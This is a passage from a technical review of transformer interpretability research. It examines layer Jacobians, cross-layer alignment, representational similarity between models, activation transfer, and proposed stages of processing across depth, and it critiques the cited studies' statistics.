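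This approximation is doubtful for transformers, because a Jacobian describes how the step changes when the hidden state changes, rather than the step itself. Most of the models normalise the hidden state before attention, so making the state 1% longer doesn't change what attention adds. It also barely changes what the feed-forward part adds, provided the state is much longer than attention's output. J x(l) is therefore close to zero, although the real step isn't. Jacobians are better suited to describing the difference between two nearby trajectories in the same context. Each layer multiplies this difference by I + J, where I is the identity matrix. If the layers are coupled, they keep adding to the difference along the same output directions.

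### From lopsided to nearly symmetric layers

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) later computed the full Jacobian, I + J, for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They passed each hidden state through the layer on its own, so attention could not draw on other tokens. They then averaged the 1,000 Jacobians at each layer before comparing directions. Their alignment results therefore describe a layer's average action without context and do not measure how much this action varies between tokens.

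For each averaged Jacobian, they measured self-alignment, the overlap between its 64 strongest input directions and its 64 strongest output directions. Self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which only stretches, shrinks or reverses vectors along perpendicular axes. If the input and output directions were unrelated, it would be about 0.016 in Llama and OLMo and 0.025 in Gemma.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
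|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In all three trained models, the layers become more symmetric with depth. For Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts also computed the Henrici departure, which is zero for both symmetric matrices and rotations. It fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in later ones. The early layers are therefore far from being either symmetric or rotations, and Fernando and Guitchounts's description of them as dominated by rotation is misleading. These layers respond most strongly to inputs along one set of directions and produce outputs along another.

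Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which indicates rotation. But a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about 98.8% complex eigenvalues, so this share isn't evidence of anything the models learned.

The symmetry of the late layers comes largely from the skip connection. Suppose J responds only to the first coordinate and adds a fifth of it to the second. Its input and output directions are at right angles, so its self-alignment for the strongest direction is 0. The skip connection adds the identity to J, giving a full Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 1). Its strongest input direction is at 42° to the first axis and its strongest output direction is at 48°, so the self-alignment is 0.99. Adding the identity makes an asymmetric response look almost symmetric and changes which directions are strongest.

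In Llama, the self-alignment of J alone stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The size of J relative to the full Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52, so the identity increasingly dominated. Growing hidden states are a likely reason, since the same small displacement changes the normalised vector half as much when the state is twice as long. The untrained OLMo is even more symmetric than the trained one, which also suggests near-symmetry doesn't require training.

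Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to follow a small displacement through the whole model. They measured the effective rank of the product, an estimate of how many directions carry most of its strength. In Llama, it was about 436 for the last layer and 6.7 for all 32 layers. In OLMo, it was about 326 for the whole model before training and 42 after. Small differences between hidden states therefore tend to end up along a few directions as a result of training.

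Fernando and Guitchounts go too far in concluding that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, because effective rank also falls when a few directions grow and the others remain intact. If a matrix stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, its effective rank is about 20. A low effective rank also doesn't mean that paths converge, since differences can grow along the few strong directions.

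### Shared directions and hand-offs

Fernando and Guitchounts also looked for coordination between successive layers and found little. This seems to contradict coupling, but the two studies compare different directions:

- Aubry and colleagues compare one layer's input directions with another layer's input directions, and output directions with output directions.
- Fernando and Guitchounts compare one layer's output directions with the next layer's input directions, a relation they call forward alignment.

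If every layer responds only to the first coordinate and adds its output to the second, the layers are perfectly coupled, but forward alignment is zero because no layer responds to what the previous one added. If instead the first layer turns a change in the first coordinate into a change in the second, and the next layer turns a change in the second into a change in the third, forward alignment is perfect and there is no coupling.

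Forward alignment for the full Jacobian averaged 0.016 in Llama, which is the chance level, and only 0.019 without the skip connection. In OLMo, alignment without the skip connection rose from the chance level of 0.016 before training to an average of 0.060 after it, and reached 0.09 to 0.15 at layers 6 to 14. Training can therefore produce some coordination of this kind, but it was weak in OLMo and almost absent in Llama.

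The Llama results also limit how strong coupling can be. If two neighbouring layers had identical input directions, the first layer's forward alignment would equal its self-alignment. So wherever the self-alignment of J is well above 0.02, a forward alignment near 0.02 rules out perfect coupling among the 64 strongest directions. Aubry and colleagues base their explanation of exponential growth on the assumption that input and output directions coincide, which conflicts with the low self-alignment of J.

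Evidence from the weights supports the distinction between coupling and hand-offs. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) compared the strongest singular vector of each weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B with that of the corresponding matrix in the next layer. For the matrices that read from the residual stream to compute queries and keys, the average absolute cosine between input directions was 0.82 for queries and 0.77 for keys. For the matrices that produce each block's outputs, the average between output directions was 0.89 for attention and 0.70 for the feed-forward part. Unrelated directions would give about 0.01. The matrix that computes attention's values was an exception, at 0.13. Llama 3.1 8B thus has closely matching weights in neighbouring layers, at least along the strongest direction, even though it shows almost no forward alignment.

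Jeong and colleagues also trained small 16-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one version, neighbouring layers had an alignment of 0.85 between their input directions, but only 0.15 between one layer's output direction and the next layer's input direction. The skip connections give neighbouring layers similar error signals during training, so their weights receive similar updates. The strongest directions of these updates had an alignment of 0.95 before training had changed any weights. Part of the resemblance between layers may therefore come from how training works rather than from any benefit to the model.

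Jeong and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from the feed-forward layers of a transformer with 34 million parameters. The alignment of the gate matrix in these layers fell from 0.66 to 0.37, but perplexity rose only from 41.9 to 43.2. This is a single run, and the alignment of weights isn't the same as the coupling of Jacobians. Still, it is a reason for caution about the correlation with benchmark scores, because performance fell only slightly when the gate matrix lost much of its alignment.

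### Whether alignment lasts through training

The continued rise of coupling in Pythia may not be typical. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* tracked the feed-forward weights of six models from four families during training. In all six, the dominant directions of neighbouring layers aligned early, first near the output and then towards the input. This alignment persisted in Pythia and BLOOM but gradually faded in OLMo-2 and TinyLlama.

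The study attributes the difference to the feed-forward design. Pythia and BLOOM use GELU, a smooth nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. OLMo-2 and TinyLlama use SwiGLU, which applies two matrices to the same input, passes the gate matrix's output through a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the two results number by number. But these model families also differ in their training data and other design choices. Training two networks that differ only in the feed-forward part would show whether SwiGLU is responsible.

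But SwiGLU doesn't always leave a model without alignment. Llama 3.1 8B uses it, and Jeong and colleagues found alignments of 0.80 and 0.61 between the input directions of the two matrices and 0.70 between the output directions of the matrix that follows them. The two studies may also measure different things, since Jeong and colleagues looked only at the strongest direction of each matrix in the finished model. Tracking the same alignment measure and the coupling of the Jacobians while both kinds of model train would show whether layers whose weights lose alignment also stop responding to the same directions.

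## Different models given the same text

The axes of two models' hidden states are unrelated, so the simplest way to compare the models is to check whether texts with similar hidden states in one also have similar hidden states in the other. Wolfram and Schein did this for every layer of 24 models. Matches were far more common than chance predicts, and most common between layers at similar relative depths. This suggests that language models pass through similar representations in a similar order. It is less clear that they process text in the same way, because they learned from similar text and attempts to pass hidden states from one model to another have had mixed results.

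### Every layer against every layer

The 24 open-weight models come from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They have 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. Nearly all are transformers, but Falcon Mamba 7B has no attention and carries information forward through the text in a running state. The models are not all independent. In 60 of the 276 possible pairs, both models come from the same developer, and some pairs consist of a base model and its fine-tuned version.

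Wolfram and Schein took their 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that are mostly news articles. They computed the nearest-neighbour overlap between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, using ten neighbours per text. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 42, this gives a table of 1,344 overlaps.

For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma share seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Many of these neighbours end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter, so the overlap may simply reflect that ending. By layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours have changed, but six of the new ones are also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein found no obvious feature that these later neighbours share.

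They claim that neighbours change from layer to layer within a model, and that layers at corresponding depths of different models have similar neighbours. Neither claim would be surprising without the other. If neighbours never changed, we could learn nothing about the path from agreement between models, and if they changed differently in each model, the changes could be arbitrary.

Layers of different models can be similar without following a common sequence. Wolfram and Schein gave the models 2,048 strings of 100 random characters. Early and late layers of different models were often similar, because they grouped strings that ended in the same few characters. But early layers of one model also resembled late layers of another, and the middle layers had little in common. The evidence for a shared progression is therefore the diagonal in the table, where overlaps are higher between layers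 at corresponding depths than between other layers, rather than high overlap alone.

### How strong the diagonal is

On web text, the average overlap was higher near the diagonal than away from it for every pair of models. A t-test gave p-values of at most 0.0000008, but it assumes that the entries of a table are independent, which they aren't, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein therefore also cut each table into blocks of 5 by 5 entries and reassembled randomly chosen blocks 100,000 times. This preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers but destroys any larger pattern. The highest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005 with these blocks and 0.015 with blocks of 10 by 10.

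These p-values don't measure how closely the depths correspond. If one model has m layers and the other has n ≥ m, the test counts layer j of the first as corresponding to layers j to j + n − m of the second. This region covers 3% of the table for two models with 32 layers each, but 61% for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, which have 80 and 32 layers. For that pair, the test only shows that overlaps are lower in the two corners of the table, where early layers of one model are paired with late layers of the other.

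Two equally deep models can also pass the test if the neighbours change only once instead of gradually. Suppose the first 16 of 32 layers have one set of neighbours in both models, and the last 16 have a completely different set. The average overlap is then 1 on the diagonal and 0.48 elsewhere.

The position of the best match is better evidence of a gradual progression. For each layer of one model, Wolfram and Schein found the most similar layer of the other, and it was at roughly the same relative depth in every pair of models. The depths do not match exactly. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama is 31% of the way through the model, and layer 20 of Gemma is 48%.

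The mismatch can be larger when the models differ a lot in size. The early layers of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B match almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller. If the first 16 layers match one to one, the halfway point of Mistral corresponds to a point a fifth of the way through Llama. Time warping would suit such pairs better than matching layers by relative depth, because it allows for uneven pacing.

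The diagonal still appeared when only one neighbour was used instead of ten, and when the texts were film reviews. When one model received English book passages and the other their German translations, the overlaps were lower and the diagonal was weak. Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version were similar at all corresponding depths on web text, but their late layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction following.

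Other measures give somewhat different results. Wolfram and Schein found about as much similarity in the middle layers as at either end. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compared the distances between all pairs of 160 passages in five models. The average rank correlation between models was at least 0.90 for the embeddings, which mostly reflects shared words. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle layers and was about 0.65 at the last layer. The closest neighbours may therefore be similar across models at every depth, while the larger distances differ more in the middle layers.

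Whether a diagonal appears also depends on the measure. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), similarity followed the diagonal for pairs of vision models but spread across much of the table for pairs of language models. Wolfram and Schein mention several earlier studies whose measures did not reveal a diagonal, and claim only that some properties of the hidden states follow this pattern.

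The main gap in this evidence is that it includes no untrained models. Even without training, texts that end in the same token start out as neighbours. Attention with random weights then adds roughly an average over the whole text at each layer, so in later layers the neighbours would be texts that share many tokens. Two untrained models could both show this change in neighbours, so part of the diagonal might appear without any learning.

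### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. As evidence, they compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models' representations of the captions shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models' representations of the images.

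For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared all layers and kept only the highest score. The hypothesis is therefore about where representations end up as models improve, not the order in which a model passes through them. Two models with the same representations in opposite orders would still get a perfect score. Wolfram and Schein use the same measure of neighbour overlap, but their main result is about the order of the layers.

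Several papers from 2026 question how to interpret such scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider hidden states raise the CKA score expected by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best score from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400.

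To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belongs to which image and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They took the score that only 5% of shuffled analyses exceed as a threshold and computed

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. For instance, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

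Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this calibration may itself distort the trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the highest score. Suppose the best score rises from 0.5 in a small model to 0.6 in a large one, at layers where chance is 0.1 in both, while chance at some other layer rises from 0.2 to 0.45. The calibrated score then falls from 0.38 to 0.27, but it would rise from 0.44 to 0.56 if only the best-scoring layers were used. For the first Llama models, the same calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the CKA trend kept its sign. They therefore regard convergence on distances as an open question.

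Neighbour overlap has a different weakness, because it depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of neighbours at ten but increased the number of captioned images from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. The overlap remained stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the two models group inputs into similar broad categories but differ on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues agree that at least part of the fall comes from this change of scale.

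### Which of these problems affect layer-by-layer comparisons

Width cannot explain Wolfram and Schein's diagonal, because it does not affect the neighbour overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.5% here. Choosing the best-matching layer would also raise that figure only slightly. If the layers were unrelated, the overlap would have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 percentage points, so even the highest overlap among the 2,560 layer pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B would be around 0.7%.

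Layer-by-layer comparisons that use CKA are more vulnerable. Shi and colleagues show that the average CKA for randomly paired inputs is

√(P₁ P₂) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs, and P₁ and P₂ measure over how many directions the hidden states of the two layers spread. This spread changes with depth, so CKA can rise and fall from layer to layer even if two models have nothing in common. Debiased CKA avoids this.

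Wolfram and Schein may have used too few texts, because comparing ten neighbours out of 2,048 texts is fairly coarse. The diagonal still appears when they use a single neighbour, which is ten times finer. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of language models or pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of 1 and 15 million items. However, they compared only the best layers, and one of the pairs was OpenLlama 3B and 13B, which belong to the same family. Repeating the layer-by-layer comparison with a million texts would show whether the diagonal also persists at that scale.

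### Passing hidden states between models

Even when two models' hidden states have similar neighbours, one model may not be able to use the other's states. To test whether it can, researchers fit a map from one model's states to the other's and check how well the second model, or a classifier trained on its states, works with the mapped states.

An independent researcher informally compared six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The researcher first computed debiased CKA on 10,000 texts at nine evenly spaced relative depths. For each of the four pairs from different families, the highest value for any two layers was between 0.18 and 0.22, and the average was between 0.05 and 0.11. None of 500 random shufflings of the texts reached the observed values, so the similarity is real but weak. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the maximum was 0.91 and the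 average was 0.61. But this pair is poor evidence about independently trained models, because Meta created both by pruning the same larger model.

The researcher then fitted linear maps on general text and tested whether a simple classifier trained on one model's states also worked on the other model's mapped states. Between the two Llama models, it recognised sports news with 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of a classifier trained directly on the larger model. Between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy was 71% for sports news, 64% for toxic language, and no better than the 50% expected from guessing for sentiment. Fitting the map on the news texts instead lowered the accuracy for sports news to 50%. More relevant data should not make the map worse, so the problem may lie in how the researcher fitted it rather than in the models.

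Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, went a step further and inserted mapped states into a running model. The models were Qwen2 0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B and FLAN-T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to later as well as earlier ones. AI agents ran the experiments, which had two parts:

1. A small neural network learned to map one model's middle-layer state for a question to the other's. Cárdenas Piepereit then checked whether the mapped state was closer to the second model's own state for that question than to its states for 19 others.
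2. The second model received only the prompt "Answer:". Halfway through its layers, the mapped state replaced the hidden state of the last token, and the model then generated 25 tokens. The test was whether the hidden states of this text were closest to those of the original question. As a control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the mapped state of a different question.

| From → to | Mapped state matches the right question | Generated text matches the right question | Control |
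|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23% | 0% |
| Qwen2 → Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen2 → FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would give 5%. The maps to Phi-3-mini and Mistral therefore carried some information about the question, but only Phi-3-mini seemed to use it. Even Phi-3-mini's text usually didn't answer the question. For example, a state for "What is the square of 9?" led to a calculation of a triangle's area.

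The positive result is fragile. There were 7 successes in 30 trials, but each of the ten questions was tried three times, so all seven could come from only three questions. The failures with Mistral are also hard to interpret. The mapped states probably represent averages over all tokens of a question, and a model may be unable to use such an average at a single position, even one from its own layers. Inserting Mistral's own state for each question would show whether the method works within one model.

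Cárdenas Piepereit also compared Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 with untrained versions of themselves. In the middle layers, neighbour overlap was 0.18 to 0.30 with training and 0.05 to 0.06 without it, which suggests that training creates most of this agreement. CKA gave the opposite result, at about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models, but both CKA values could be due to chance because the comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts. With 48 inputs, the formula for randomly paired inputs gives a CKA of about 0.02 if one direction dominates both models, and about 0.81 if the states spread over 38 directions.

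A close fit between hidden states does not guarantee successful transfer either. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) mapped states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M with a linear map that explained about 88% of the variance, but inserting the mapped states into the larger model did not improve its performance. However, the smaller model may not have contained any information that the larger one lacked, in which case even a perfect map would not have helped.

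*Think Before You Speak* (2026) passes hidden states from a stronger model to a weaker one. Qwen3-4B answered 87.8% of a set of science questions correctly on its own. Mixing in states from Qwen3-8B with a weight of 70% raised this to 92.0%, the larger model's own score, but replacing the states completely lowered it to 83.6%. The smaller model therefore benefited from the larger model's states only when it kept some of its own, even though both models belong to the same family.

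Trained translators can also connect models from different families. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) passed internal states between small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. With Llama as the receiver, one translator scored 41.5 when the sender was Qwen or Gemma and 42.1 when it was another copy of Llama. Passing text scored 30 to 36. States from another family were therefore almost as useful as Llama's own. This does not show that the models' states were similar to begin with, because a trained translator can make up for large differences.

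None of these results show that two models follow the same path, which would require a single map that works at every depth.

### Comparing features instead of whole states

A hidden state combines many pieces of information, and two models might share only some of them. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a hidden state from a long list of features with only a few active at a time, can help separate them. Some features respond to something recognisable, such as French text or dates. Researchers can pair each feature in one model with the feature in another whose activity on the same text is most similar, then measure how closely each pair matches.

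In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention. Wolfram and Schein note that Wang and colleagues also found more similarity between layers at similar depths. This agrees with the diagonal for Falcon Mamba 7B and suggests that the common order does not depend on attention. But the two models Wang and colleagues compared were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, so the similarity could still come from the data.

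Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same hidden states can find different features, so a poor match between two models' features does not prove that the models differ. Lan and colleagues (2024) also compared models through sparse autoencoders, but according to Wolfram and Schein, the similarity measure Lan and colleagues used did not reveal a diagonal.

### Shared text or shared processing?

Similar training text could lead different models to follow similar paths through their layers. The models may have learned from the same documents, perhaps including some of the test texts, since OpenWebText consists of public web pages. Or they may have learned from different documents with the same statistical patterns. In both cases, training pushes the models to predict similar next tokens, which would tend to make their late layers alike.

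The structure of language might explain why models also agree in earlier layers, where similar predictions alone seem a less likely explanation. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* describes text as having a hidden hierarchy, in which words depend on phrases and phrases on more abstract content. The best way to predict the next token is then to infer the levels of this hierarchy from the words. If successive layers do this, models trained on such text will have similar states at corresponding depths. The theory correctly predicts that the states for a sentence and its translation are most alike in the middle layers. It also predicts that removing from each layer whatever is linearly predictable from the previous one should make these states more alike, and in pretrained models it did.

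On this account, models process text similarly because they learned from text with the same structure, so shared text and shared processing are compatible explanations. The differences between measures also fit this account. In a simplified model, Shi and colleagues prove that two learners trained with different objectives can learn the same nearest neighbours but different distances between inputs. This could explain why models from different families have clearly similar neighbours but low CKA.

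The evidence so far favours the view that the diagonal comes mainly from the text. It appears with and without attention, but is weak between English and German and absent for random strings. However, random strings are so unlike normal text that the models may not process them in their usual way.

A clearer test would be to train small models from scratch and vary the text and the architecture separately. Some models with the same architecture would learn from the same documents, some from other documents of the same kind, and some from a different kind of text, such as novels instead of news. Models with different architectures would all learn from the same documents. Every model would use the same tokenizer, and the test texts would be new to all of them.

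If agreement between models depends on their processing the same documents, it should drop whenever the documents differ. If it depends on general patterns in the text, it should persist across different documents but weaken between novels and news. If it depends mostly on architecture, it should persist between novels and news but weaken between transformers and Mamba models.

Strong agreement in such an experiment would show only that the hidden states are similar, and two models can reach similar states by different computations. To test the computations more directly, one could take the hidden states from one layer of the first model, use fitted maps to convert them into hidden states for each layer of the second in turn, and let the second model finish the prediction. If both models perform the same steps in the same order, the predictions should be best when the second model takes over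 at the corresponding depth. If the predictions are equally good at other depths, the fitted maps are probably compensating for missing or repeated steps.

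## Depth profiles: shared stages and differences that identify a model

Researchers can also compare how hidden states change across the layers of two models by plotting a summary number, such as step length, against relative depth. These depth profiles test sense (d) and need no map between the models' axes. Several groups have concluded from such profiles that language models pass through the same few stages. Others use profiles to tell models apart. Models can share stages and still be distinguishable because the stages describe averages over many texts, and models differ in how individual texts deviate from those averages.

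### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested what each layer contributes in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They either deleted one layer, so that the hidden states skipped it, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Both interventions severely disrupted the models' predictions at the first layer. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions after the same swap. Lad and colleagues report that the models otherwise retained 72% to 95% of their accuracy, and that deeper models were more robust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only deleting the first layer noticeably raised perplexity.

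In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting. If the steps are small, the Jacobians suggest why. Let f₁ and f₂ be the vectors that two neighbouring layers add, and J₁ and J₂ their Jacobians. The hidden state after both layers is then approximately

normal order: x + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + J₂ f₁(x)

swapped: x + f₂(x) + f₁(x) + J₁ f₂(x)

first layer deleted: x + f₂(x).

Deleting a layer removes a whole step, while swapping two neighbouring layers changes only the last term, which describes how one layer responds to what the other has just added. The weak hand-offs that Fernando and Guitchounts found between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation. In the middle of a model, the order of two neighbouring steps seems to matter less than having both.

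Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some of them on Phi models as well, and proposed four stages:

1. In detokenization, the first layers join tokens that belong to the same word or name. Attention concentrates on the preceding few tokens.
2. In feature engineering, which lasts until about the middle, the model gathers information about the text. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
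3. In prediction ensembling, the logit lens begins to approach the final prediction. "Prediction neurons", feed-forward units that raise the scores of particular tokens, become common and peak at about 85% of the depth.
4. In residual sharpening, the last few layers contain more "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, than prediction neurons.

They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and say stages can overlap. The interventions mainly separate the ends of the model from its middle. The boundary at the halfway point depends on the logit lens and the neuron counts, both of which use the output head's matrix. If an earlier layer held the prediction in directions that later layers convert for the output head, neither measure would detect the prediction there.

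### Loops among neighbouring texts

In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) examined for how many layers texts keep their positions relative to one another. They used four 32-layer models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, they linked each text to the four texts with the closest last-token states, then searched the resulting network for loops.

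Four texts A, B, C and D form a loop if A is linked to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, with no link between A and C or between B and D. If A and C become neighbours at the next layer, the link between them fills the loop with two triangles, and the loop no longer counts. Persistent homology, the mathematical method used here, records the layers at which each loop appears and disappears. Many short-lived loops mean that the texts' positions relative to each other are changing quickly.

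Gardinazzi and colleagues distinguish four phases: rapid rearrangement in the early layers, stable relations in the middle, small adjustments after that, and another rearrangement in the last two or three layers. They give no exact boundaries for the earlier phases.

The evidence for a separate middle phase is weaker than it looks, because the peak in loop survival at the middle layers comes partly from how the average is weighted. Each layer's score is the average share of its loops that survive to or from each other layer, weighted by the square of the distance between the two layers to emphasise long-lived loops. Suppose that 10% of the loops disappeared at every layer and the same number of new ones appeared. No layer would be special, but the score would be about 0.30 in the middle and 0.11 at either end, because a middle layer has no very distant layers to compare with.

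With more weight on nearby layers, survival rose until the second half of the model and dropped in the last few layers. Constant turnover would give a nearly symmetric curve, so this asymmetric curve is better evidence of rapid change near the beginning and at the end.

They also removed five neighbouring layers at a time and tested the models on Winogrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they removed early layers. It was highest when they removed layers just after the middle, and lower again when they removed layers near the end. This supports a difference between early, later and final layers, but accuracy rose gradually from the early layers to the later ones.

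### What a trained lens can find earlier

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate affine map for each layer to detect predictions that the logit lens misses. Each map adjusts the hidden state so that the output head's prediction is as close as possible to the model's final one.

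After the first layer, the trained lens ranked the model's final prediction first in about a fifth to a third of cases. The logit lens did so in about 1% of cases in the early layers, 3% to 10% in the long middle part and 30% to 50% near the end. The trained lens improved gradually from layer to layer. As with Yom Din and colleagues' maps, some of its early success may come only from common word pairs. Still, the halfway boundary that Lad and colleagues propose may partly reflect when the output head can read the prediction, rather than when the prediction first forms.

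To divide the layers into phases, Lombardo and colleagues identified the directions in which each layer's map corrects the hidden state most, then measured how similar these directions are in neighbouring layers. The similarity rises, levels off and then falls. They place one boundary in each half of this curve, and the resulting three phases cover on average 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth.

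The method therefore fixes the number of phases and, to some extent, their positions. It places a boundary where the curve lies furthest from a straight line between two of its points. A parabola has no phases, but drawing one such line in each half would still produce boundaries at 25% and 75%. Lombardo and colleagues show that curves with a single peak fit their data well, which supports a rise and a fall but not three distinct phases.

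How the boundaries move with model size is more informative. Lombardo and colleagues fitted straight lines to the models in each family, and the table shows how those lines divide ten additional layers among the phases.

| Family | Early phase | Middle phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.1 layers | 8.9 layers | 0 layers |
| OLMo 2 | 2.6 layers | 6.2 layers | 1.1 layers |

If this pattern holds more widely, matching layers by relative depth is wrong for models of very different sizes. A late phase of six layers starts at 79% of the depth in a 28-layer model but at 91% in a 64-layer model. The pattern conflicts with the results from transformers trained on synthetic data, whose similarity curves stretched evenly with the number of layers. Eight models from two families are too few to resolve the conflict.

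### Where the boundaries fall

Pandey and colleagues propose boundaries at exactly a quarter and three quarters of the depth in all three of their models. Because the fractions are identical, they probably chose the boundaries rather than estimating them separately for each model. As evidence, they report the cosine between a token's hidden states at consecutive layers, which in GPT-2 is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter and 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half.

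If a step is perpendicular to the hidden state, a cosine of 0.45 means the step is about twice as long as the state, and 0.80 means it is three quarters as long. Lombardo and colleagues found that steps are nearly perpendicular to the state in their models. The early phase may therefore show mainly that the starting vectors are short compared with the steps. With random embeddings, the cosine was above 0.92 at every layer. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the phases come from training, but this control would give the same result if the random embeddings were just longer.

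| Proposal | Basis | Early part ends | Additional boundary | Last part begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Interventions, logit lens, neuron types | After the first few layers | About 50% | About 85–90% |
| Gardinazzi and colleagues | Lifetimes of loops | Before the middle | After the middle | About 91–94% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions corrected by a trained lens | 20% | None | 79% |
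| Pandey and colleagues | Cosine of consecutive states | 25% | None | 75% |

In all the proposals, the first and last layers differ from those in between, but the boundaries are at different depths. The last part takes up a quarter of the model in one proposal and two or three of 32 layers in another. Lad and colleagues place a boundary halfway through the model, which is inside the middle phase of both three-phase proposals.

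Finding early, middle and late stages in different models is weak evidence that the models share a computation. The first layer has to work with token embeddings, and the last has to produce a state the output head can use, so both ends would probably differ from the middle even in models that had little else in common.

### How much profiles vary by model and task

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, compared profiles across 31 models and 30 tasks. Of the models, 25 are embedders, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. Some of these are encoders, in which each token can attend to the whole text, and others are decoders, in which it can attend only to earlier tokens and itself. The other six are ordinary language models. For each text, they combined the tokens' hidden states into one vector per layer by the rule recommended for the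 model, where there was one. They used three families of measures:

- Global motion: at each layer, they found the main directions in which the texts differ. "Speed" is the distance between these sets of directions at neighbouring layers, and "curvature" measures how sharply their path bends.
- Neighbour retention: they measured how much each text's set of nearest neighbours overlaps between one layer and the next.
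- Alignment with the final layer: they grouped texts by linking close neighbours at many distance thresholds, then compared the groups with those at the final layer.

The next table shows how the profiles differ between types of model. It gives neighbour retention as the average over the last third of the layers minus the average over the first third.

| Type of model | Depth of sharpest bend | Change in neighbour retention | Mean speed, classification | Mean speed, retrieval |
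|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders (13) | 0.56 | +0.015 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Decoder embedders (12) | 0.89 | +0.144 | 11.9 | 12.6 |
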